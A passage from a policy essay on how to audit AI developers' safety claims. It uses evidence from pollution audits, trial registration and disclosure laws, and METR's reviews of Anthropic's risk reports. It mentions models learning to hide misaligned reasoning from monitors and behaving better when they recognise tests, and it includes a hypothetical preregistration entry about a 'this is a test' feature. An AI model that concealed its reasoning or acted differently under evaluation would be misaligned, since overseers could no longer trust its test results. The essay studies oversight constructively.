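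An index could reward accuracy if somebody with access checked a random sample of the results that earned points. Suppose that each published result earns one point, that the checker reruns a share s of them, and that a result that fails the check loses its point and costs the developer a further k points. A false result then earns, on average,

1 − s(1 + k)

If the checker reruns one result in ten, the penalty k must be above 9 for false results to lower a developer's score on average. With k = 10, each false result lowers the score by an average of 0.1 points. A developer that publishes honestly but gets 5% of its results wrong still gains about 0.95 points per result, so it has no reason to stop publishing. The checker would need enough access to rerun the developer's analyses, which neither index has today.

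## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

An index that penalises false results needs an auditor to rerun the developer's analyses. If the developer hires the auditor, an unwelcome finding may lose her the next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where four economists changed how factory auditors were chosen and paid, then checked the auditors' reports.

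### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each plant chose a private auditor and paid a fee the two had agreed on. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and sent the figures to the state regulator, which could order a plant to close. The regulator could also bar dishonest auditors, but it rarely had a second measurement to check their figures against.

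Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to follow new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurement. Independent engineers back-checked the auditors by repeating a random fifth of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for readings closer to the back-checks.

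The old system produced almost no useful information. The limit for dust and soot from a chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors' readings bunched just below it. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was about 59%. Nearly all the differences between the auditors' readings and the true levels favoured the plant. Honest measurements of the same chimney can also differ, because a factory burns more fuel on some days than on others, but those differences would go in both directions.

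Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants the researchers had assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so their false reports were evidently not due to a lack of skill. Pollution also fell in the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

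A simple inequality shows why nobody can say which part of the package did the work. An auditor gains by falsifying a reading if

r·V + c > s·D

In this formula, r is the chance that the auditor loses the client by honestly reporting bad results, V is the value of that client's future business to her, c is what she saves by not measuring properly, s is the chance that she is caught, and D is what she loses if caught. Random assignment and central payment reduced r to nearly zero, because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor. Back-checks raised s, and accuracy pay raised D. The higher fee made honest measurement affordable, though an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money without measuring properly.

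Duflo and colleagues changed nearly all of this at once. They added accuracy pay a year after the other changes, which gives a hint of its separate effect, but no group in the experiment had only random assignment of auditors or only back-checks. A regulator who copies just one part therefore has no grounds for expecting an 80% improvement.

More checking doesn't help much by itself. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports that when Gujarat's regulator doubled its inspection rate for a random group of plants, compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections were also random, and they found fewer extreme violators than inspectors found when they chose the plants themselves. Regulators therefore have good reason to choose auditors at random, but less reason to choose whom to investigate that way.

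### Other industries that tried outside checks

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside checks. After a gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, its trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that members had to adopt. The association had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

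Neither study was an experiment, and companies with a bad reputation had more reason to join. But that is part of the problem with an unenforced pledge, because the companies that most need a good reputation get one without earning it.

Self-regulation can work better when the government monitors companies closely. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American facilities that had promised to find and report their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if they were under heavy regulatory surveillance, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. This suggests that steady inspection helps more than a single threat, and that regulators shouldn't rely on self-policing to reform the worst performers.

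Private auditors can also miss a great deal without being bribed. Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply global brands, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same individual had audited it before, and when the team had less experience or training. Factories that paid for their own audits may have had better conditions to begin with, so the gap may not all be bias. But it is consistent with the Gujarat result, in a different industry and across dozens of countries.

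A company can offset its carbon emissions by buying credits from a project that protects a forest. An accredited verifier, whom the project developer hires, must first approve the project's figures. *Action Needed to Make Carbon Offsets from Forest Conservation Work for Climate Change Mitigation* (Thales West, Sven Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 such projects with similar unprotected land. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

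The verifiers could have measured every tree correctly and still approved these claims. Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without protection. It loses 400, so the developer sells credits for 600. If similar unprotected forests lost only 450, the project saved 50 hectares, and the developer claimed twelve times that. The error is in the prediction, which the rules gave developers a lot of freedom to make. Better pay or random assignment wouldn't have solved this, because a verifier whose job is to confirm that a developer followed the rules will approve a bad figure if the rules allow it.

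Financial auditing shows what a regulator can do when companies still hire their own auditors. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used this difference in access to compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

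Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but Lamoreaux found no such gap before inspections became possible. But inspection hasn't made auditors reliable. In 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It chooses many of these because they look risky, so the share across all audits is probably lower.

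### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

For AI, the fullest public record of audit terms comes from METR, the nonprofit that contributed to the Opus 5.5 card. Its reviews of Anthropic's claims about risk run from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states in each what it saw and what Anthropic could do to the text:

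| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, answers to a checklist, an interview with one employee | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement; no changes |
| Early 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one minor point |
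| October 2026: misalignment section of the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
| November 2026: how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | The private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Redaction of anything non-public; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. An unpaid reviewer can still lose future access, which METR needs to do this work. In the inequality above, V can stand for that access instead of future fees.

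METR's questions changed what Anthropic published. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such a penalty might teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the visible reasoning that monitors check. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Over the whole process, the number of significant problems METR listed fell from six to three.

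METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to catch misrepresentations. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one person before publication. That employee's account matched the company's, which offers little reassurance.

The early 2026 review shows how an auditor can correct a developer's summary by comparing it with the developer's other documents. Anthropic's risk report stated that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that, according to the model's published system card, three of them had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after somebody followed up with them. METR was unsure how much pressure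 the follow-up had put on them, which someone who read only "0 of 16" would not think to ask about.

This review was also the most relevant to interpretability, because Anthropic's case rested partly on an alignment assessment that included interpretability investigations. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment. It recommended measuring how often the model recognised tests and what difference that made. In November, cheema was still asking Anthropic for a figure on the difference it made.

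After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant problems and six minor ones. It published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what changed in response to its criticism. But METR also withdrew or downgraded some criticisms after receiving private explanations, which readers can't see. For example, it had asked why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, and it dropped the point after receiving an answer.

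METR gave its harshest verdict in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. An auditor who could only mark the conclusion as right or wrong would therefore have had to pass the report.

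Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less evidence for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the October review relatively lightweight and say that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. A veto is more damaging than a redaction because readers can't tell that anyone has used it unless they know that a review was under way. Anthropic had dealt with this in the early 2026 agreement by letting METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If that review had never appeared, readers could have inferred that it was unfavorable, which is the inference that Dye's silent managers avoid.

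The November assessment had the opposite weakness, because METR saw a great deal but readers saw little of it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern when the subject is the pace of AI research. Under the agreement, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let this unwelcome conclusion stand, but outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, as they previously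 had to take Anthropic's.

The terms have been improving. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's own hacking incidents gave it wider access than the early reviews had, and Anthropic said in September that it intended to extend the initial eight weeks for as long as METR thought necessary. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the team has six people, with company laptops and office space. The article quotes Anthropic as giving up any veto and limiting redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

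These categories are narrower than the right METR described in November, which was to redact anything non-public. The next few reviews will show which rule applies in practice, and METR is allowed to say which one does.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The May review is some evidence that friendship does not make METR lenient. But nobody rechecks METR's work, and any problem it was too friendly to look for would go unrecorded. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, but a regulator could fix this without replacing METR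 by making the access a legal duty.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to bring in independent external auditors or evaluators. The signatories set no dates at first. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of that month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

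The companies hire the auditors, so they will also choose and pay them unless someone arranges otherwise. The companies' commitments are voluntary, and the dated ones require them to publish only the timetable. None of the commitments requires them to publish an audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing one.

This looks a lot like the old system in Gujarat and is weaker in some respects. Gujarat's auditors at least had to measure specified pollutants against a legal limit and send the results to a regulator. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to examine a narrow set of controls that the company had picked. The board committee may help. American companies have outside directors hire their financial auditors for similar reasons, but those auditors also face public inspection.

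Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the signatories did not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent review of the assessors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, which it argues would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

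Both writers work in the industry that would gain from their proposals. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule that only accredited firms may audit would keep out some of her competitors, perhaps including small nonprofits like METR. But the research on Gujarat, factory audits and accounting, by researchers who had nothing to sell, supports her points about conflicts of interest and inspecting the assessors. It offers less support for accreditation, which carbon verifiers already had.

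Anthropic, one of the signatories, has shown how the arrangement might work. In September it chose the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better.

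Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, so Accenture will evaluate a product that it also earns money from installing. Commercial ties like this led ESG raters to give higher ratings to their new owners' clients. Accenture's ties to Anthropic don't prove that its evaluators will be lenient, but METR has no comparable conflict.

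In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to hiring auditors this quickly. She argues that developers don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of measuring loss of control is too young for talk of auditing. The history of carbon offsets supports her, because auditors officially approved figures that rested on bad rules. For interpretability reports, though, her objection applies mainly to the conclusions. An auditor can already confirm that a developer examined the number of transcripts it claims, or that a probe flagged 36% of them. The auditor should certify those facts and say plainly that the certification doesn't cover the safety argument built on them.

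### Terms to ask for

A regulator, or a fund that several developers pay into, should choose the auditor and set the fee in advance. An experiment in Gujarat supports this arrangement, though only as part of a package of changes. Drawing lots is harder here than in a field with hundreds of auditors, because perhaps only a handful of organisations could audit a frontier developer's interpretability work. The regulator could still draw from a short list and let each developer strike out one name. Competing developers have given the same evaluator access before, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

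The individual auditors should change every few years, because factory auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Replacing the whole audit organisation would be wasteful, since a new team needs weeks to learn a developer's tools.

A second team should back-check the auditor. If it repeats a random fifth of her results, as in Gujarat, the chance that it misses all m results she falsified is about 0.8ᵐ, or 33% for five false results and 11% for ten. An interpretability report may contain only a few numbers that matter, and the team would miss a single false one four times out of five. It should therefore recompute every number that the safety argument depends on, which takes little work once it has access to the stored transcripts and activations. Part of the auditor's fee could depend on whether the two sets of results agree, but none of it should depend on whether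 they favor the developer.

The contract should deny the developer a veto and list what it may redact. The November assessment suggests adding two rights. The auditor should be able to say which of her conclusions depend on redacted evidence, as METR could, and a government body with security clearance should receive the unredacted report so that somebody outside the company can judge her reasoning. The start of an audit and its intended scope should be public from the first day.

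METR's experience also supports asking the developer for written answers to specific factual questions, with the right to follow up. By asking one such question, METR uncovered the training pressure that Anthropic had at first called negligible. The auditor should choose which employees to interview, since those who volunteer through an open call may have the least to complain about. She should publish her reviews of both the first draft and the final one. Otherwise a developer could submit a careless report, let the auditor fix it and get credit for a clean result.

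Unlike the carbon verifiers, the auditor must be free to criticise the developer's thresholds and definitions as well as its arithmetic. She should disclose any other business with the developer, and a firm that helps sell the developer's models shouldn't audit them. A public body should inspect a sample of her files, as the accounting board does, and publish what it finds.

Finally, the auditor's report should go to an authority that can act on it. Responsible Care, which had no sanctions, failed, while Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up when a regulator that could close them received accurate readings. No such authority enforces the White House accord, so an auditor who signs a contract under it should at least secure the right to report serious unresolved findings to the government and to tell the public that she has done so.

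## Fixing in advance what must be reported

An auditor can approve a misleading interpretability report even after confirming every number in it, if the developer ran fifty analyses and showed her only the five it preferred. A regulator can limit this selection before any analysis begins, through standardisation or registration. Standardisation fixes what every developer must report and in what units. Registration requires a developer to record publicly what it will measure and report before it runs an analysis. Medicine has used registration the longest, while most of the evidence on standardised disclosure comes from environmental and consumer law.

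### Registration in clinical trials

A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If the researchers choose their headline result after seeing the data, a useless drug can look effective. Suppose each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is

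1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the researchers need only one favorable result. Registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, are meant to prevent this. Before a trial starts, researchers record its primary outcome, the one used to judge whether the treatment worked.

The best-known evidence that registration matters is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

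This comparison is only suggestive. None of the earlier trials had registered in advance and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. For example, ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for new treatments to add a benefit, and the institute became more directly involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before and 64% after, so the later drugs did not have to outperform stronger treatments. But the two researchers accept that their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

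The most useful evidence comes from the later group of 25 registered trials. In 12 of them, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to report that measure as the main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the 57% before 2000.

Some forms of registration have worked better than others. *Preregistration in practice* compares psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for registering their plans with similar studies that had not. The registered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results just as often. Registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result, have a better record. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*,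 they tend to contain fewer positive findings. In one comparison, 353 researchers also rated the methods in registered reports as more rigorous than those in ordinary papers. Careful researchers may simply prefer this format, but a journal that has approved a plan is also more likely to notice when the paper departs from it.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

Most journals don't check whether researchers report the outcomes they planned to report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period with the plans recorded beforehand, and found discrepancies in 58. The trial researchers had left out 45% of the secondary outcomes they had planned to report, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing the additions. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against this. Goldacre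 and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two journals published none.

Those figures come from a few weeks at five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools 89 articles and estimates that 29–37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50–75% in a secondary one. Changes that researchers openly declared do little harm, but these rates include them, so the rate of hidden switching is lower by an unknown amount.

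Changes to a pre-specified outcome can be small. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, of which 76 had a major discrepancy. In 32 of the 76, the researchers had measured the outcome at a different time from the one they registered. An AI developer could make many similar changes, such as reading activations from a different layer or moving a probe's threshold. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a study of stroke trials in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. Innocent changes of plan would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

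Some researchers never report their results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely past a legal deadline to submit them. In March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that 30% of 544 registered malaria trials led to no publication or other report.

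Even without enforcement, a registry lets readers see which trials were planned. A researcher with a bad result therefore can't hide among those with no result, as Dye's managers could. The FDA could count the missing results only because researchers had registered the trials.

But somebody has to compare the plan with the report to catch switched outcomes. In an experiment that the 2023 review cites, telling peer reviewers about a study's registration made no difference. *Discrepancy review* tested whether journals could instead assign one reviewer to look for discrepancies. The work is tedious, but Goldacre and colleagues needed only one to seven hours per trial, and a regulator could spend that long on each important claim in a system card.

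Late registration is harder to detect in interpretability research than in medicine. A clinical trial has to recruit patients over months or years, so late registration is usually visible from the dates. A developer can run a probe in an afternoon, get a good result, and register the plan the next day. One safeguard is to require developers to register their plan before they finish training the model. They then cannot have seen results from the final weights when they registered, and the fingerprint of those weights will have a later date than the plan. They could still have practised on earlier snapshots, so an auditor should also supply some new transcripts after registration.

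### Disclosure laws that changed conduct

Since 2013, listed companies in the UK have had to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8% compared with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The emissions data came from the verified records of the EU's carbon market, not from the annual reports, so companies could not have produced the fall by changing what they wrote in those reports.

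The result is surprising because the figures for individual plants were already public. The law made companies add them up and print the total where investors would see it. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimates a fall of about 16%, and an earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues estimates 14–18%. The same law introduced other environmental and social reporting, which may have contributed to the fall.

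In the United States, thousands of industrial facilities began measuring their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which first published the data in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing. After publication, emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of Canadian facilities. Tomar found no significant fall while the facilities were reporting only to the EPA, but he had to estimate pre-2010 emissions to test this.

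Other facilities seem to have been the most important readers. Facilities that emitted more than their peers for the same output made larger cuts once they could see their peers' figures. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. But he found larger cuts at facilities whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that managers were also worried about future laws. The facilities certify their own figures, so some of the reported fall may not have been real. However, their owners also increased capital spending, which is consistent with replacing equipment.

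Partnership on AI reports that developers increasingly disclose information privately to governments. A regulator who receives interpretability results in confidence can act on them, but other developers can't compare their own methods with them. Public reporting programmes can also end. *U.S. EPA to Scrap Requirements to Report Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Segal, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the EPA proposed ending its greenhouse gas reporting programme. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2025) opposed the proposal, partly because the programme supplies standardised data to other agencies and to industry.

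Mailing information to customers can reduce violations even when those customers can't switch suppliers. A 1996 US law made water suppliers give their customers a yearly report on contaminants, and larger suppliers had to mail it. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations of drinking-water rules by 30–44%. Households rarely have a choice of supplier, so the drop probably came from complaints and embarrassment. But suppliers do much of the testing themselves, and some of the drop may reflect changes in how they tested.

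The evidence on restaurant hygiene grades has held up less well. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their last inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the hospital data in 2019 and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures in southern California. They found no good evidence that the grades had made anyone healthier. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Ho co-wrote, cites his earlier work on restaurant grading to warn that enforcing a disclosure rule can take resources away from more serious offences.

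### Green labels for investment funds

The EU tried to standardise what investment funds disclose about sustainability without first defining sustainability precisely. Under its Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, which took effect in 2021, Article 8 covers funds that promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 covers funds that have sustainable investment as their objective. The articles were only supposed to determine what fund managers had to disclose, but managers quickly began to advertise "Article 8" and "Article 9" funds as if these were official grades. A fund could qualify for Article 8 with modest commitments and still own shares in oil companies. When regulators clarified what Article 9 required, managers moved hundreds of funds down to Article 8.

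ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, responded with guidelines on fund names, which have applied to new funds since November 2024 and to existing ones since May 2025. A fund with a sustainability term in its name must use at least 80% of its investments to meet its stated environmental or social aims. A fund with an environmental term generally can't hold companies that earn 10% or more of their revenue from oil. A manager can comply by selling the shares or by dropping the term. Many dropped it, which made their funds' names less misleading without making the funds greener. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Articles 8 and 9 with new categories that have minimum criteria.

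The carbon and drinking-water laws had three advantages over the fund categories: lawmakers had defined what companies should measure, readers could compare companies' figures, and someone could respond to them. These conditions don't guarantee success, since hygiene grades also met them and may not have prevented illness. Looser rules can sometimes help too. *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* describes how two Chinese stock exchanges required some companies to report on a broad range of social and environmental topics, after which pollution fell in the cities where more of those companies were based. Still, the fund categories show the risk of giving companies an official term without defining it.

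Downar and colleagues point out that emissions are unusual even among sustainability topics in having an accepted physical measure. There is no such measure for "awareness" in a model, so AI regulators should standardise the things developers can count, such as transcripts examined, analyses run and planted faults missed. They should avoid creating a category called "interpretability-verified" that developers could use in marketing.

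### Formats for reporting on AI

Researchers have already designed several formats for reporting AI evaluations. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation should come with a standard account of who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 existing reports from developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on each topic. The average was 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed the work.

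In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) use software to assemble such records from public results. Their collection covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

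Evaluation cards would reveal when a developer omits its settings, but not when it omits a whole analysis. Reuel and colleagues leave out commitments made before a run because they want fields that evaluators can fill from published material, and they refer readers to preregistration systems instead. That makes sense for a tool that has to work without developers' cooperation, but a regulator can demand cooperation. It should therefore add a dated plan, a complete list of the analyses run, the rule for choosing any printed examples, and the result that would have counted against the claim. Audit cards already include fields on access and payment.

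The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, is closer to a legal format. Signatories with the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report that includes random samples of inputs and outputs from their tests. Random sampling is a good defence against hand-picked transcripts. But the public gets at most a summary, and the code doesn't require developers to register their interpretability analyses in advance.

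When a form asks open questions, companies can use their answers to promote their products more than to inform readers. Hundreds of vendors have completed the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 questions that American state and local governments put to companies selling them AI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed sheets and found that 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations". Vendors told the researchers that they saw the form partly as a way to reach customers, which is understandable because the completed sheets go into a searchable public registry. Some officials still found the sheets useful as a starting point for further questions.

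A legal duty to disclose doesn't necessarily produce better answers. California's AB 2013, which took effect in 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. An early draft required "a description" of the data, but lawmakers reduced this to "a high-level summary" after industry objected. Shen and colleagues looked at what three developers published. OpenAI wrote in general terms that it uses public data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google issued one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail, but the researchers conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. A fourth developer, xAI, sued to block the law.

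Shen and colleagues trace this to a gap between what the law aims to do and what it requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs to search the training data or have someone search it for her. She can't find out from a summary, however honest it is. The law also assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no common format, so disclosures are hard to compare. Developers that disclose more may also face copyright or privacy lawsuits, which gives them a good reason to stay vague.

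A regulator writing rules for interpretability reports can start with what a reader needs to find out. To judge whether a developer left out a result that would have changed her mind, the reader needs a list of the analyses the developer planned and ran. A requirement to "describe interpretability work" would let the developer omit that list.

### A specimen entry

As an example of a useful entry, suppose researchers at the hypothetical developer with 400 safety tests believe that their model contains a feature that represents "this is a test" and makes the model behave better. They register this claim before training ends and complete the entry when they publish.

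| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model has a feature that represents "this is a test", and it complies with fewer harmful requests because of that feature. |
| Dates | Plan registered on 2 March. Final weights, with fingerprint, on 9 March. |
| Method | Train a sparse autoencoder on layer 30. Take the feature that best separates 500 labelled transcripts. Set the suppression strength on 50 other prompts, then leave it unchanged. |
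| Analyses planned | (1) Use the feature to sort 200 new transcripts, half of them tests. (2) Check it on 100 real conversations that look artificial. (3) Rerun the 400 safety tests with the feature suppressed. (4) Repeat this with 20 random features that disturb the output equally. (5) Retrain the autoencoder with 10 random seeds. |
| Analyses run | All five, and one unplanned: the 400 tests at double strength. |
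| Results | The feature sorted 176 of the 200 new transcripts correctly (88%). Compliance rose from 8 of 400 tests (2%) to 36 (9%). Nine of the 10 retrained autoencoders had a matching feature. |
| Baseline | With a random feature suppressed, the model complied in between 5 and 14 of the 400 tests. |
| Failures | The feature was wrongly active in 39 of the 100 artificial-looking conversations. At double strength, a third of the answers were garbled. |
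| What would have counted against the claim | Less than 80% correct in analysis 1 or 2. A rise in analysis 3 no larger than the largest in analysis 4. A matching feature in fewer than 8 of the 10 autoencoders. |

The claim fails by the developer's own standard because the feature correctly classified only 61% of the artificial-looking conversations. The developer can still report that suppressing the feature makes the model comply more often, since 36 is far above the result for any random feature, but must drop the label "this is a test". The feature seems to respond to text that looks artificial, whether or not anyone is testing the model.

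Without the entry, the developer could have printed the 88%, the 2% and the 9% beside the original label, and the reader would have been misled about what to do next even though every number was true. Writing more natural tests should make the model's test results more trustworthy if it reacts to artificial-looking text, but may not help much if it can recognise tests by other means.

The unplanned run at double strength doesn't count against the developer, which only has to list it and label it as unplanned. An auditor can check the list against the developer's computing records and check that every registered plan led to a published result or an explanation. The regulator can publish the names of developers whose results are overdue. The FDA's figures suggest that many results will go unpublished if nobody does this.

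### Whether a template would freeze the science

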